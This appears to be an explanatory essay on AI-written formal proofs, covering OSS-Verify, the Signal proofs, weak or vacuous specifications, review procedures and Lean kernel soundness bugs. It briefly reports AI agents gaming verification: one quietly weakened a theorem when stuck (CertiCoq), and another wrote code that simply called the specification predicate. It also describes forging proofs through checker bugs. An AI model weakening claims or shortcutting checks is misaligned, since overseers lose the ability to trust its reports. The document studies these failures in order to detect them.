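Verifying an operating system requires a specification, which takes experts to write. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, avoided most of that work by using existing tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports security proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software, continually running it on generated inputs and watching for crashes.

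To fuzz a library, a programmer writes a harness, a short function that passes raw bytes to it. A simplified one might look like this:

```c
int TestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  Doc *doc = parse(data, size);
  if (doc) free_doc(doc);
  return 0;
}
```

The fuzzer calls this function with one input after another. Even at 10,000 inputs a second, it would need about 58 million years to try every input of just eight bytes. The study turned each harness into a theorem about all inputs up to a size limit, and Claude had to prove it. The difference between the usual description of the result and the theorem is considerable:

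- **Headline:** Claude verified 123 open-source libraries, as the title of Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, has it.
- **Theorem:** For each of 239 compiled harness programs, and for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, in a model of a single-threaded Linux process on a RISC-V processor.

The second sentence follows EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) and the description of the machine model in *Pre-QED* (2026), which calls the project OSS-Verify.

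The harness is an attractive specification because it is short enough to read and the model doesn't choose it. People had generally already written these harnesses for testing, so Claude couldn't make its task easier by choosing a weaker specification. But there are about two harnesses per library (239 for 123 libraries), and *Pre-QED* points out that each proof covers exactly the calls its harness makes. The example above parses a document and frees it, so the theorem doesn't cover the calls an application makes to delete an item and print the rest. A harness may also always pass the same options, or skip inputs its writer considered uninteresting. These restrictions are acceptable for a fuzzer, which only has to find some bugs, but a proof holds only within them, and *Pre-QED* doubts that these harnesses are a good fit for verification.

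The theorem also guarantees little about whether the program's results are correct. A `parse` function that rejected every document would pass unless the harness included an assertion against it. A separate part of the work established a much stronger kind of claim. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the published standard for the zlib format, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the study.

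OpenNET reports that attempts to prove these theorems exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and that Claude prepared fixes. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Proof attempts are good at finding such bugs because they have to account for every memory access. If the prover can't show that an access stays in bounds, either the proof lacks an invariant or the code is wrong, and the missing condition often suggests an input to test. These discoveries may matter more to users than the theorems do. If a harness could reach a bug, the no-crash theorem is true only of the repaired code, so anyone still running an older release has no guarantee.

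The proof also applies only to the RISC-V program, where it removes the compiler from the trusted base. Most laptops and servers have x86 or Arm processors, and their copies of libexpat contain different instructions, produced by a different part of the compiler. Somebody who installs the x86 version has good evidence that the source code is sound, but still has to trust a compiler.

### What DeepMind proved about Signal

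A month later, Google DeepMind applied AI to a much more demanding claim. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes proofs about libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. The proofs concern machine code for 64-bit Arm processors, the kind found in most phones.

Signal's protocol has two main parts. A handshake called PQXDH lets two people agree on a secret key, and the Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys as they exchange messages. The proofs establish four properties:

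- **Handshake secrecy:** an outsider can't learn the key that the two people agree on.
- **Authentication:** each of them is really communicating with the other.
- **Forward secrecy:** somebody who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages.
- **Post-compromise security:** after such a theft, the conversation becomes private again once the two sides have exchanged fresh keys.

Security properties about keys and secrets are much less directly related to a program's instructions than the absence of crashes is. A program can run without crashing and still reuse an old key. The proof has to connect how the instructions change memory with an abstract description of who knows which secret.

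Cryptographers usually write that description in one of two ways, and Chaudhuri and colleagues use both. A symbolic proof treats encryption as perfect, so an attacker without the key learns nothing from an encrypted message. The attacker may intercept, replay and recombine messages, but can't do mathematics on them. A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits and bounds an attacker's chance of success, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. Symbolic proofs are simpler, but they can't reveal a weakness in the encryption itself.

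People guide one agent in writing the claim as a specification in Lean. Other agents then search for proofs on their own, and the system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. This check would catch an agent that quietly weakened a theorem when it got stuck, as one did in the CertiCoq project, because the agent would have proved a different statement.

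Again, the popular account is broader than the result:

- **Headline:** DeepMind's engineers produced a "mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol", in the words of Ferreira (2026), in *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*.
- **Theorem:** One compiled Arm program, which uses libsignal's code to set up one-to-one sessions and exchange messages, has the four properties, given the formal model of the processor and the assumptions about cryptography.

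The compiled program is a purpose-built small harness that doesn't contain all of libsignal, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists what the proof leaves out: group chats, the Android and iOS apps, side channels such as timing, and key generation. The theorem would therefore still be true if a phone generated its keys from predictable random numbers, even though an attacker could then guess the keys and read every message.

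The headline is also slightly wrong about what is new. Researchers had analysed Signal's protocol on paper and with proof tools for years. Chaudhuri and colleagues say theirs are the first proofs to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. This matters because a sound protocol doesn't help if the code departs from it. The proofs revealed no new flaws in the parts they covered. The team also reintroduced historical bugs into the code, which is a good test of the specification because a theorem that could still be proved with a known security bug restored would be too weak.

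### How long the proofs are

Published line counts for the Signal proof differ. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, give over three million. The technical report gives about 6.5 million, which depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor rules. The two counts don't strictly contradict each other, but the technical report's is more specific, and most of the press used it.

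| Compiled program | Size | Lines of proof | Lines per instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 kernel | 8,725 instructions | 1.6 million (includes some user programs) | about 180 |
| Typical OSS-Verify harness | 18,000 instructions | 600,000 | about 33 |
| Signal harness | 560 kilobytes | 6.5 million | at least 46 |

The figures for OSS-Verify come from OpenNET, and the size of the Signal program comes from Antipov (2026), in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались*. An Arm instruction takes four bytes, so 560 kilobytes hold at most about 140,000 instructions. The xv6 proof probably needs so many lines per instruction because it has to cover eight cores running at once and a power cut at any moment. OSS-Verify's proofs total about 180 million lines. Divided by 239, that averages around 750,000 lines each, so some must be much longer than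 the typical 600,000.

Nobody has to read these proofs if the checker is sound, which is why Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models. Human reviewers do have to read the trusted lines, of which the Signal project has 26,000. That is only 0.4% of the whole, but at a hundred lines an hour it would take one reviewer 260 hours. Much of that work can be reused for other Arm programs, because the rules for Arm instructions stay the same.

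Necula and Lee's proofs were small enough to send with the code, but a proof of 600,000 lines is too big to send to every phone with every update. More likely, the developer or an independent laboratory would check the proof once on a large computer and sign the program. The user would then have to trust the signer again, which proof-carrying code was supposed to make unnecessary. This is still better than an ordinary signature, because the signer vouches for a check that anyone with the proof can repeat.

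Updates also create work for the prover. A proof about machine code concerns particular bytes, and a new compiler version or a changed setting can alter thousands of them even if the source stays the same. The prover must then repair the proof, although a model may be able to reuse much of it. *Pre-QED* lists the cost of the tokens that models consume among the first things to reduce, along with duplicated work on shared code. In OSS-Verify, each program is statically linked, so it contains its own copy of every library it uses. If two harnesses call the same memory allocator, Claude has to prove it safe twice unless there is a way to reuse proofs.

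### When the model writes the code as well

Most of this effort comes from proving things about code, such as xv6 and libsignal, that was not designed to make proofs easy. A model that writes new code can make proofs easier by giving every loop a fixed limit, capping the nesting depth, allocating all memory at the start and not sharing data between threads. A similar design choice, rebuilding the red-black tree instead of editing it in place, saved thousands of lines of proof. The savings should be larger still for machine code, where a single instruction can require dozens of lines of proof.

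The model can also choose a language that suits the proof. It could write C for CompCert, or use a language with a good source-level verifier. In the Anthropic study, according to OpenNET, Claude also generated a new interpreter for part of Python. It wrote the interpreter in Rust and used Verus, so the work took place at the source level.

A more radical possibility is to have no compiler. A research note from zkSecurity describes AI agents that write RISC-V assembly and its Lean proof together, for operations of the Ethereum virtual machine, which runs programs on the Ethereum blockchain. One operation takes two 256-bit numbers from a stack and replaces them with their sum. In words, the claim is:

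> If the top two numbers on the stack are a and b, then afterwards the top number is (a + b) mod 2²⁵⁶, and the stack pointer has risen by 32 bytes.

The pointer rises by 32 because two 32-byte numbers have become one. The processor's registers hold only 64 bits, so the code has to add the numbers in four pieces and carry between them. RISC-V has no carry flag, but the code can detect a carry by checking whether the sum is smaller than one of the numbers added. With two decimal digits, for example, 75 + 60 leaves 35, which is less than 75, so there was a carry. A person could easily forget a case here, but the proof takes only 20 lines. The note's author can read such proofs after about ten years in program verification, and suspects that this skill is becoming obsolete.

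Assembly written this way runs on one kind of processor, and few people could maintain it by hand. These limits matter less if a model can rewrite the code and the proof whenever the claim changes, but the owner then depends on having such a model. Kleppmann would rather have AI-generated code with a proof than handwritten code "with all its artisanal bugs". That seems right for a function with a one-line claim like the one above. For a large application, the hard part is stating the claim, and choosing assembly doesn't make that easier.

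A consumer who orders new code should usually ask for a proof about the source, then test the executable to catch errors that the compiler introduced. The source-level proof still holds if the compiler changes, and it applies on any processor. A proof about the machine code is worth the effort for small pieces that handle keys or read untrusted files, where one stray memory write can undo every other guarantee. The C library that draws previews of uploaded reports is one such piece. If the company obtained a no-crash theorem for it, the theorem would have to cover the company's own processor and the calls that its server actually makes. The company could make sure those calls are covered by using the harness as the only way into the library. Otherwise, it may be less work to have a model write a new preview function that draws only the first page and refuses any file over a megabyte.

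## Checking that the claim says what was meant

Whether a proof is about source code or machine code, a weak specification lets wrong code pass. Suppose a developer asks for a function that returns the largest number in a list, so that [5, 3, 7] gives 7. In Dafny, the developer could express this as a predicate, which is a named condition:

```dafny
predicate IsMax(r: int, nums: seq<int>)
{ r in nums && forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= r }
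```

The result must be one of the numbers, and no number in the list may be larger. Dafny accepts all five of the following functions, although none of them searches for the largest number:

```dafny
method NoClaim(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
{ r := 0; }

method AlwaysTrue(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  ensures r in nums || r !in nums
{ r := 0; }

method TooWeak(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
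  ensures r >= 0
{ r := 0; }

method Impossible(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |nums| == 1 && nums[0] < nums[|nums| - 1]
  ensures IsMax(r, nums)
{ r := 0; }

method EasyOnly(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  requires forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= nums[0]
  ensures IsMax(r, nums)
{ r := nums[0]; }
```

Given [5, 3, 7], the first four return 0 and the last returns 5. `NoClaim` has no postcondition, and the postcondition of `AlwaysTrue` holds for every possible output. The postcondition of `TooWeak` rules out only negative results. It is also too strict, because Dafny would reject a correct function that returns −2 as the largest of −5 and −2.

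The last two have the right postcondition, but their preconditions are too strict. In a list of one number, the first item is also the last, so `Impossible` requires that number to be smaller than itself, which has the same effect as `requires false`. `EasyOnly` requires the first number to be the largest already, which excludes [5, 3, 7] and every other list that needs a search. Its precondition leaves the search to the caller, just as the file function left the path check to its caller.

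### Three questions about verified code

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single "verified" rate mixes up three questions:

1. Did the checker accept the program?
2. Does the proof refer to the specification?
3. Does the specification match the requirement?

The distinction came from an audit by VCG's developers of their own system, in which some AI agents write Dafny specifications and others write the code and proofs. They estimated that about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted had no postcondition that mentioned the specification.

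They answer the second question with a simple rule. The specification is in a separate file, which defines predicates and functions such as `IsMax`. A method passes the rule under this condition:

> At least one of the method's postconditions contains the name of a predicate or function that the specification file defines.

A script can check this rule in under ten milliseconds without a solver. The rule rejects `NoClaim`, `AlwaysTrue` and `TooWeak`. But it checks only names, so it would reject a correct postcondition that wrote out the two conditions of `IsMax`, and it would accept `ensures IsMax(r, nums) || true`, which is always true. Vempaty and colleagues describe a predicate called `MaxCorrect` that accepts any non-negative number. A method that names it passes the rule and can still return 0 for [5, 3, 7].

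Vempaty and colleagues applied the rule to a pipeline that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025, in which a model writes Dafny code and a compiler turns it into Python. They reran the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 on three sets of programming problems, with ten attempts at each problem.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
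| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Share of accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Share of accepted programs that refer to a specification-defined predicate or function | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, only about 30 of the 1,625 accepted programs passed the rule. But the pipeline's prompt, which Vempaty and colleagues copied word for word, never asked for postconditions. Its worked example was a method with no postcondition, plus a main program that compares some outputs with expected values at run time. During verification, Dafny assumes these comparisons succeed instead of proving them. Dafny's acceptance still established other properties, such as termination. Most of the programs were also right, since 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed the basic tests. The experiment is therefore good evidence against measuring correctness by acceptance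 rate, but it isn't evidence that the pipeline or the model did badly at what the prompt asked for.

Vempaty and colleagues also stress that a claim isn't necessarily empty just because it doesn't refer to the specification. On each benchmark, 3% to 8% of the accepted programs had a postcondition with no such reference, and some of these may have been good.

For the third question they used VCG, which now enforces the rule on every component. On a set of short Rust tasks called MBPP-Rust, VCG produced 1,080 programs in which every component was verified and passed the rule, and 124 of them (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On the LeetCode problems in VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed. A weak specification is an obvious possible cause, but the error could also be in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the code that connects the program to the test, or in the test itself. Vempaty and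 colleagues don't say which cause is most common.

The other 1,316 verified VeriContest programs passed the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues then checked the claims by comparing the preconditions with reference ones and running the postconditions on right and wrong outputs. Only 535 of the programs (40.7%) passed every check. So the code was often right when the claim was not, and a user who tests only the code can't discover this. The weakness starts to matter when a model later rewrites the function and a worse version still satisfies the old claim.

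### Exposing empty claims

The `assert false` test, which Kamran and colleagues used on their file function, would catch `Impossible`. *KaPilot* (2026) uses the same idea with Kani, a model checker for Rust. It adds `false` as an extra postcondition and counts the specification as non-vacuous only if verification succeeds without it and fails with it.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, add a matching test for postconditions, in which Verus tries to prove that the postcondition holds for every input and output. This would catch `AlwaysTrue`. They ran both tests on 7,081 model-written specifications that Verus had accepted along with the code. Only 104 (1.5%) were empty in either way, so weak claims deserve more of a reviewer's time than empty ones.

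Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) point out in *DafnyCert* that the solver can miss a contradiction. Tolmach and Klaus describe one that would be easy to miss. A model had to formalise the deliberately wrong statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). It declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is impossible and the false statement has a valid proof. The written condition looks fine because the contradiction comes from the type of x.

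A concrete input is better evidence. If [5, 3, 7] satisfies all the preconditions, they can't contradict each other. Trying this input also exposes `EasyOnly`, which passes both tests for emptiness.

### Running the claim on known answers

A postcondition is a yes-or-no condition on an input and an output, so a reviewer can evaluate it on cases where the answer is known. *Verus-SpecGym* does this with four kinds of case. Its example is a function that returns the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from zero, or −1 if the number is absent.

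| Case | Right verdict | Mistake it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Valid input: [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Precondition accepts | Precondition forbids repeated numbers |
| Invalid input: [3, 2, 3] | Precondition rejects | Precondition checks only the length |
| Right output: −1 when looking for 24 in the first list | Postcondition accepts | Postcondition allows only positions in the list |
| Wrong output: 3 when looking for 20 in the first list | Postcondition rejects | Postcondition allows any position that holds a 20 |

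The cases came from Codeforces, a programming-contest site where contestants submit inputs designed to break each other's programs. On 581 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every case 77.8% of the time, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6% if the benchmark had used only valid inputs and correct outputs, so almost half of its failures were specifications whose only fault was accepting invalid inputs or wrong outputs. In a group of 187 problems for which it wrote a wrong specification, it solved 153 in Python, so the difficulty of the problems wasn't the main cause of these failures. It was also an unreliable reviewer, approving 49 of 191 wrong specifications that it had written.

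If a reviewer tries only the wrong output −1 for [5, 3, 7], `TooWeak` rejects it and appears sound, but it accepts 0, which is also wrong. To measure how much such cases miss, Wang and colleagues made 943 small changes to specifications that they had proved equivalent to a reference. The cases detected 82% of the changes. They caught nearly all of the preconditions that had become too strict (391 of 394), but a smaller share of the loosened preconditions (46 of 62) and weakened postconditions (334 of 415). In one task, they missed the removal of the condition N > 0 because every invalid input also broke another condition. Each invalid input should therefore break only one condition, and each wrong output should violate only one requirement.

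The cases detected none of the 72 strengthened postconditions because the code's outputs still satisfied them. These misses matter less to a consumer, who gets a stronger guarantee than expected, but the extra requirement could later rule out a legitimate change to the code.

Of the 7,081 specifications that Verus accepted, 23.6% failed on at least one known case. Of those that passed every case, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference. The others may still be correct, since a proof can fail because the solver stops before reaching an answer. Overall, 42.3% passed every check, while about 24% were shown to be faulty, either by a counterexample or by a proof that the claim was empty. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones probably do better.

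A workflow can get more programs accepted while producing worse claims. With GPT-4o, the AutoVerus workflow got 77.0% of its programs accepted and StarVerus got 73.4%. But 12.6% of the AutoVerus postconditions held for every output, right or wrong, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) found a similar gap with Kimi-K2.7-Code on Rust tasks. The model had as many programs accepted with its own specifications as with reference ones. When success also required the specification to cover the task's requirements, its score was 34 percentage points lower with its own specifications than with the reference ones.

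Some postconditions can't be executed, for example because they refer to all whole numbers. Somebody then has to prove the verdict for each case, and a failed proof is hard to interpret. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, had six models write Rocq specifications for HumanEval. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, with 28.05%, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 1.22%. Yang and colleagues mainly blame invalid Rocq code. Only 13 of DeepSeek's 164 specifications compiled, compared with 128 of Gemini's. Proofs were also hard even when experts wrote the specifications. Gemini proved the right outputs on every case for only 30.49% of those. In a further comparison, replacing the models' specifications with the experts' raised the results by about 5 percentage points on average, while using a stronger prover raised them by about 3. A consumer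 can avoid these proofs by asking for postconditions that a program can evaluate.

### Changing the code to test the claim

A reviewer can also look for loose specifications by introducing errors into the code, as was done for Lean4Commit0. *MutDafny* (2025) automates this for Dafny by making small changes, called mutations, to a program and rerunning the verifier. If Dafny accepts the changed program, either the change did not affect its behaviour or the specification is too weak.

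The method has exposed faults in serious projects. IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny, was meant to carry out each request exactly once, and its code did so, but its specification didn't require it. Silva and colleagues recount how researchers disabled the removal of duplicate requests with a small patch, and Dafny still accepted the program.

Silva and colleagues call a specification strong if exactly one output satisfies it for every allowed input, and weak if more than one output satisfies it for some allowed input. To show that a specification is weak, their tool finds a changed program that still verifies and an input for which its output differs from the original's. One benchmark function computes how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high, but its postcondition requires only a non-negative result. The tool replaced the whole body with `result := 0`,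 and Dafny accepted it. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with steps of at most 1, the original returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

To show that a specification is strong, the tool calls the function twice with the same input and tries to prove that the results agree. For a function `Max` with the postcondition `IsMax`, this would be:

```dafny
method Twice(nums: seq<int>)
  requires |nums| > 0
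{
  var a := Max(nums);
  var b := Max(nums);
  assert a == b;
}
```

Dafny uses only the specification of `Max` here, not its body, so the proof must hold for any two results a and b that the specification permits. With `IsMax`, a is in the list and b is at least as large as everything in the list, so a ≤ b. By the same argument b ≤ a, so the two are equal. With the postcondition `r >= 0`, a could be 0 and b could be 7, so the proof fails.

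Silva and colleagues classified 3,910 Dafny methods from two benchmarks in this way, 91.3% of them automatically, and found 3,323 weak specifications. The crudest mutation, which replaces the whole body with default values, exposed 68.7% of a sample of 431 weak specifications, using only 0.6% of the mutants that the full set of mutations would generate.

A strong specification can still be wrong. One that requires the smallest number in the list is just as strong as `IsMax`. The test also considers only allowed inputs, so the specification of `EasyOnly` would count as strong. A weak specification may be what the user wants, since some tasks have several right answers and a safety claim such as "this function opens no file outside this folder" is meant to allow many different programs. To check a safety claim, the reviewer should replace the function's body with one that does the forbidden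 thing, such as writing to "../../etc/passwd" in the upload example. If Dafny accepts the new body, the claim doesn't rule out what it was meant to forbid.

### Writing the specification twice

A second specification, written independently from the same request, can reveal mistakes that tests of the first were not designed to find. If the two differ, either one of them is wrong or the request is ambiguous. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* gives the example of a task that requires dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but leaves open whether a single-digit month is acceptable, which only the person who made the request can settle.

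Comparison can also expose errors in specifications that people already trust. One reference specification in the study by Wang and colleagues required the minimum of an array to be no larger than any item, but did not require it to be one of the items. All 11 accepted specifications that five models had written for this task included the missing condition. After Wang and colleagues added the condition to the reference, Verus proved 10 of the 11 equivalent to the corrected version. They reviewed 61 suspicious-looking references and judged 36 of them probably defective, though the rate among all 762 is presumably much lower. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* flagged 80 of 161 reference specifications in a Lean benchmark at least once. One kind of fault comes from subtraction on Lean's natural numbers, where 3 − 5 is 0, so a condition about a difference can lose information.

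The second specification helps only if it is really independent. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one agent turned the entry rules of a clinical trial into a Dafny predicate, `MatchSpec`. Another agent was supposed to write code from its own reading of the rules, and Dafny then checked whether the code matched the predicate. In one case, the second agent's code was just this:

```dafny
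method CheckEligibility(age: int, bmi: real)
  returns (eligible: bool)
  ensures eligible == MatchSpec(age, bmi)
{ eligible := MatchSpec(age, bmi); }
```

The code agrees with the predicate because it calls the predicate. An automatic check for such shortcuts found only this case across the experiment's four model pairings. The naming rule of Vempaty and colleagues would have accepted it, since the postcondition mentions `MatchSpec`.

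Two models can also misread a request in the same way, and comparing their specifications won't reveal that. If the second model sees the code, it may describe what the code does instead of what the user wanted. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) investigates this risk by giving models a requirement together with code that may be wrong. It seems safer to give the second model only the request.

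### What people can judge

At some point a person has to compare the specification with what they wanted, and people don't seem to be good at this. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 participants each judged ten postconditions and rated their confidence. They judged poorly and were overconfident, even though they only had to decide whether a postcondition described a function whose code they could see and assume to be correct. Comparing a formula with an intention that nobody has written down is probably harder.

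Experts can also mistake weak specifications for strong ones. In one of the two benchmarks that Silva and colleagues examined, 19 of the 185 specifications that people had labelled as strong turned out to be weak. High ratings from readers therefore offer little reassurance. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students reviewed 70 pairs of code and specifications and rated the specifications from the paper's own system highly, but the study didn't measure whether they would have noticed a wrong one.

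One way to help people check code is to show them a version that is easier to read. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates Python code into a restricted form of English, mostly by fixed rules. The system then highlights lines that may not match the request and asks the user a specific question about each, such as whether the program should skip certain records.

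They first studied bugs in code from two models and found that most were visible in the English version, 156 of 191 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 169 of 203 for Claude Opus 4.7. Nearly half of the visible bugs arose because the request left something open and the model made its own choice. The bugs that weren't visible mostly concerned details of Python, such as the wrong use of a library function.

With this kind of review, the share of correct programs rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and benchmark. But the "users" in these tests were language models that could see the correct solution. Yuan and colleagues report that their study with real people also favoured their system, but with eight participants and eight tasks, it is too small to show how much ordinary users would gain.

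The same approach would suit specifications. Fixed rules could turn `IsMax` into "r is one of nums, and every item of nums is at most r." A fixed rule always translates the same formula the same way, whereas a model's free translation, like the comments in Viverra, may not match the formula. A reviewer can then draw attention to what is missing by asking a specific question, such as what the function should return for an empty list. No number satisfies `IsMax` in that case, so the developer has to add a precondition or choose another answer.

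### An order for the review

A consumer who receives code with an accepted claim can start with the cheapest checks and send the claim back at the first failure. For the largest-number function, the review could go like this:

1. **Read the function's signature.** There should be a postcondition, and the consumer should have written or approved every precondition.
2. **Try real inputs on the preconditions.** These should include [5, 3, 7] and awkward cases such as [4], [−5, −2], [7, 7] and the empty list. If the preconditions exclude an input, the consumer needs a reason and a plan for what happens when that input arrives anyway.
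3. **Replace the body with something useless or forbidden.** The checker should reject `r := 0`. For a safety claim, it should reject a body that performs the forbidden action.
4. **Run the postcondition on known answers.** For [5, 3, 7] it should accept 7 and reject 5 and 8. The number 5 is in the list but isn't the largest, and 8 is larger than everything but isn't in the list, so each tests one half of `IsMax`.
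5. **Look for other permitted results.** If each input has only one right answer, the checker should be able to prove that two calls agree. Otherwise, the consumer can mutate the code and examine the changed programs that still pass.
6. **Get a second specification.** Another model should write it from the request alone. The person who made the request then resolves any differences.
7. **Read the final version in plain language.** The reader should be someone who knows what the code is for, and the translation should follow fixed rules where possible.

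The first four steps take little work for a small function and catch all five bad examples. The other three are worth the effort when many programs will depend on the claim or a mistake would have serious consequences. The consumer has to repeat the review if the specification changes, but only needs to rerun the checker if the code alone changes. A fixed policy such as the rule about /srv/reports therefore needs the full review only once.

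## Checking what the proof takes for granted

A claim can express exactly what the consumer meant and still be false of the program that runs, because every proof rests on assumptions that may be wrong. Some of them are in the proof files, as commands that make the checker accept a statement without proof. The others concern the checker, the libraries, the compiler, the operating system, the processor and the build. A script can find the first kind in seconds, so it makes sense to audit those first.

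### Statements accepted without proof

Here are three lines of Lean:

```lean
theorem small (n : Nat) : n < 100 := by sorry
theorem inBounds (i : Nat) : i < 100 := small i
#print axioms inBounds
```

The theorem `small` is false and has `sorry` in place of a proof. `inBounds` has a complete proof that uses `small`, so Lean's editor shows two blue check marks beside it to indicate that the kernel has accepted the theorem. The third line lists every axiom that `inBounds` depends on, directly or through other theorems. The list includes `sorryAx`, which comes from the `sorry` in `small`. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in the Lean Language Reference, only three standard axioms are harmless. Any other axiom in the list means that a proof is missing, somebody added an assumption, or a step relies on the result of running compiled code.

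Rocq has a similar command, `Print Assumptions`. In Dafny, `dafny audit` lists `assume` statements, lemmas without a proof, and `extern` functions with contracts. Searching only the model's own file for these isn't enough, because the gap may be in a package the file imports.

A proof can legitimately rely on assumptions. The upload function, for example, relied on the contract of `WriteReport`, whose body was outside Dafny. But somebody has to justify each assumption, and if it concerns code, a good start is to run the code and compare its behaviour with the assumption. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes how an unjustified assumption made some proofs unsound in a library for ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. Those proofs relied on an incorrect description of multiplication.

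### Bugs in the checker

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. (The conjecture says that if you keep halving even numbers and replacing each odd n with 3n + 1, you always reach 1.) Lean's kernel accepted the proof and listed no axioms. Nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted it.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains the failure in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The kernel had skipped a check on one argument in a certain kind of data-type definition. Nanoda performed that check but had a different bug. Its developers had recently fixed that bug, but the copy that accepted the proof was a week old and lacked the fix. The false proof exploited both bugs. In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) used the kernel's bug to prove that 0 = 1, again with no axioms listed, and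 points out that an attacker could forge a proof of any safety property in the same way. The attack needs code that runs inside Lean while it builds a project, and any package may contain such code.

AI tools have made these bugs much easier to find. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) credits Patrick Hulin, who used GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding another a few days earlier. After Kumar's proof, OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity, which found several more. De Moura reports that nanoda caught all of these.

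That result partly counters a claim in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026). Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel missed. He compares stored proofs to a spare car that people tow everywhere, only for it to fail when they need it. The new bugs are counterexamples, although they came from a deliberate search rather than an attack that nanoda stopped.

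A checker that accepts a false proof gives no error message, and the only symptom may be a theorem that seems too good to be true. The Lean Language Reference classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious and recommends a tool called comparator for them:

1. The consumer writes a challenge file that contains the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. The producer returns a solution file.
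3. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox and exports the finished proof as data.
4. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the theorem and every definition it uses match the challenge, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it.

The fourth step catches weakened theorems, but it would not have stopped Kumar's proof. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that his bug worked even through comparator. The `--paranoid` option therefore runs several kernels, which the consumer has to keep up to date.

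These kernels now include two that are themselves verified, which de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Claude wrote the first, con-leche, under close supervision, and proved that any collection of theorems it accepts has a model in set theory. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche's algorithm can't accept a proof that 0 = 1. The argument is slightly circular, because the official kernel checked Claude's proof.

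Con-leche still depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. The second kernel, con-ron, is a Rust translation with a proof that it follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions. The extra checking is quick, since con-leche checks Mathlib, a mathematics library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

A flaw in Lean's logic seems much less likely than a programming error. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) recounts earlier work showing that the logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory with an added axiom about certain very large infinite sets is consistent.

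Dafny doesn't normally produce a complete proof that a second kernel could check, so its users have to rely on the verifier and solver. They can at least include a false claim, such as `assert 1 == 2`, in every run and confirm that Dafny rejects it. This catches a broken set-up but not a subtle solver bug. Broken set-ups do occur. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found two faults in the verification framework of IronFleet, a system written in Dafny, that could make the framework pass incorrect programs.

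### Libraries and the runtime

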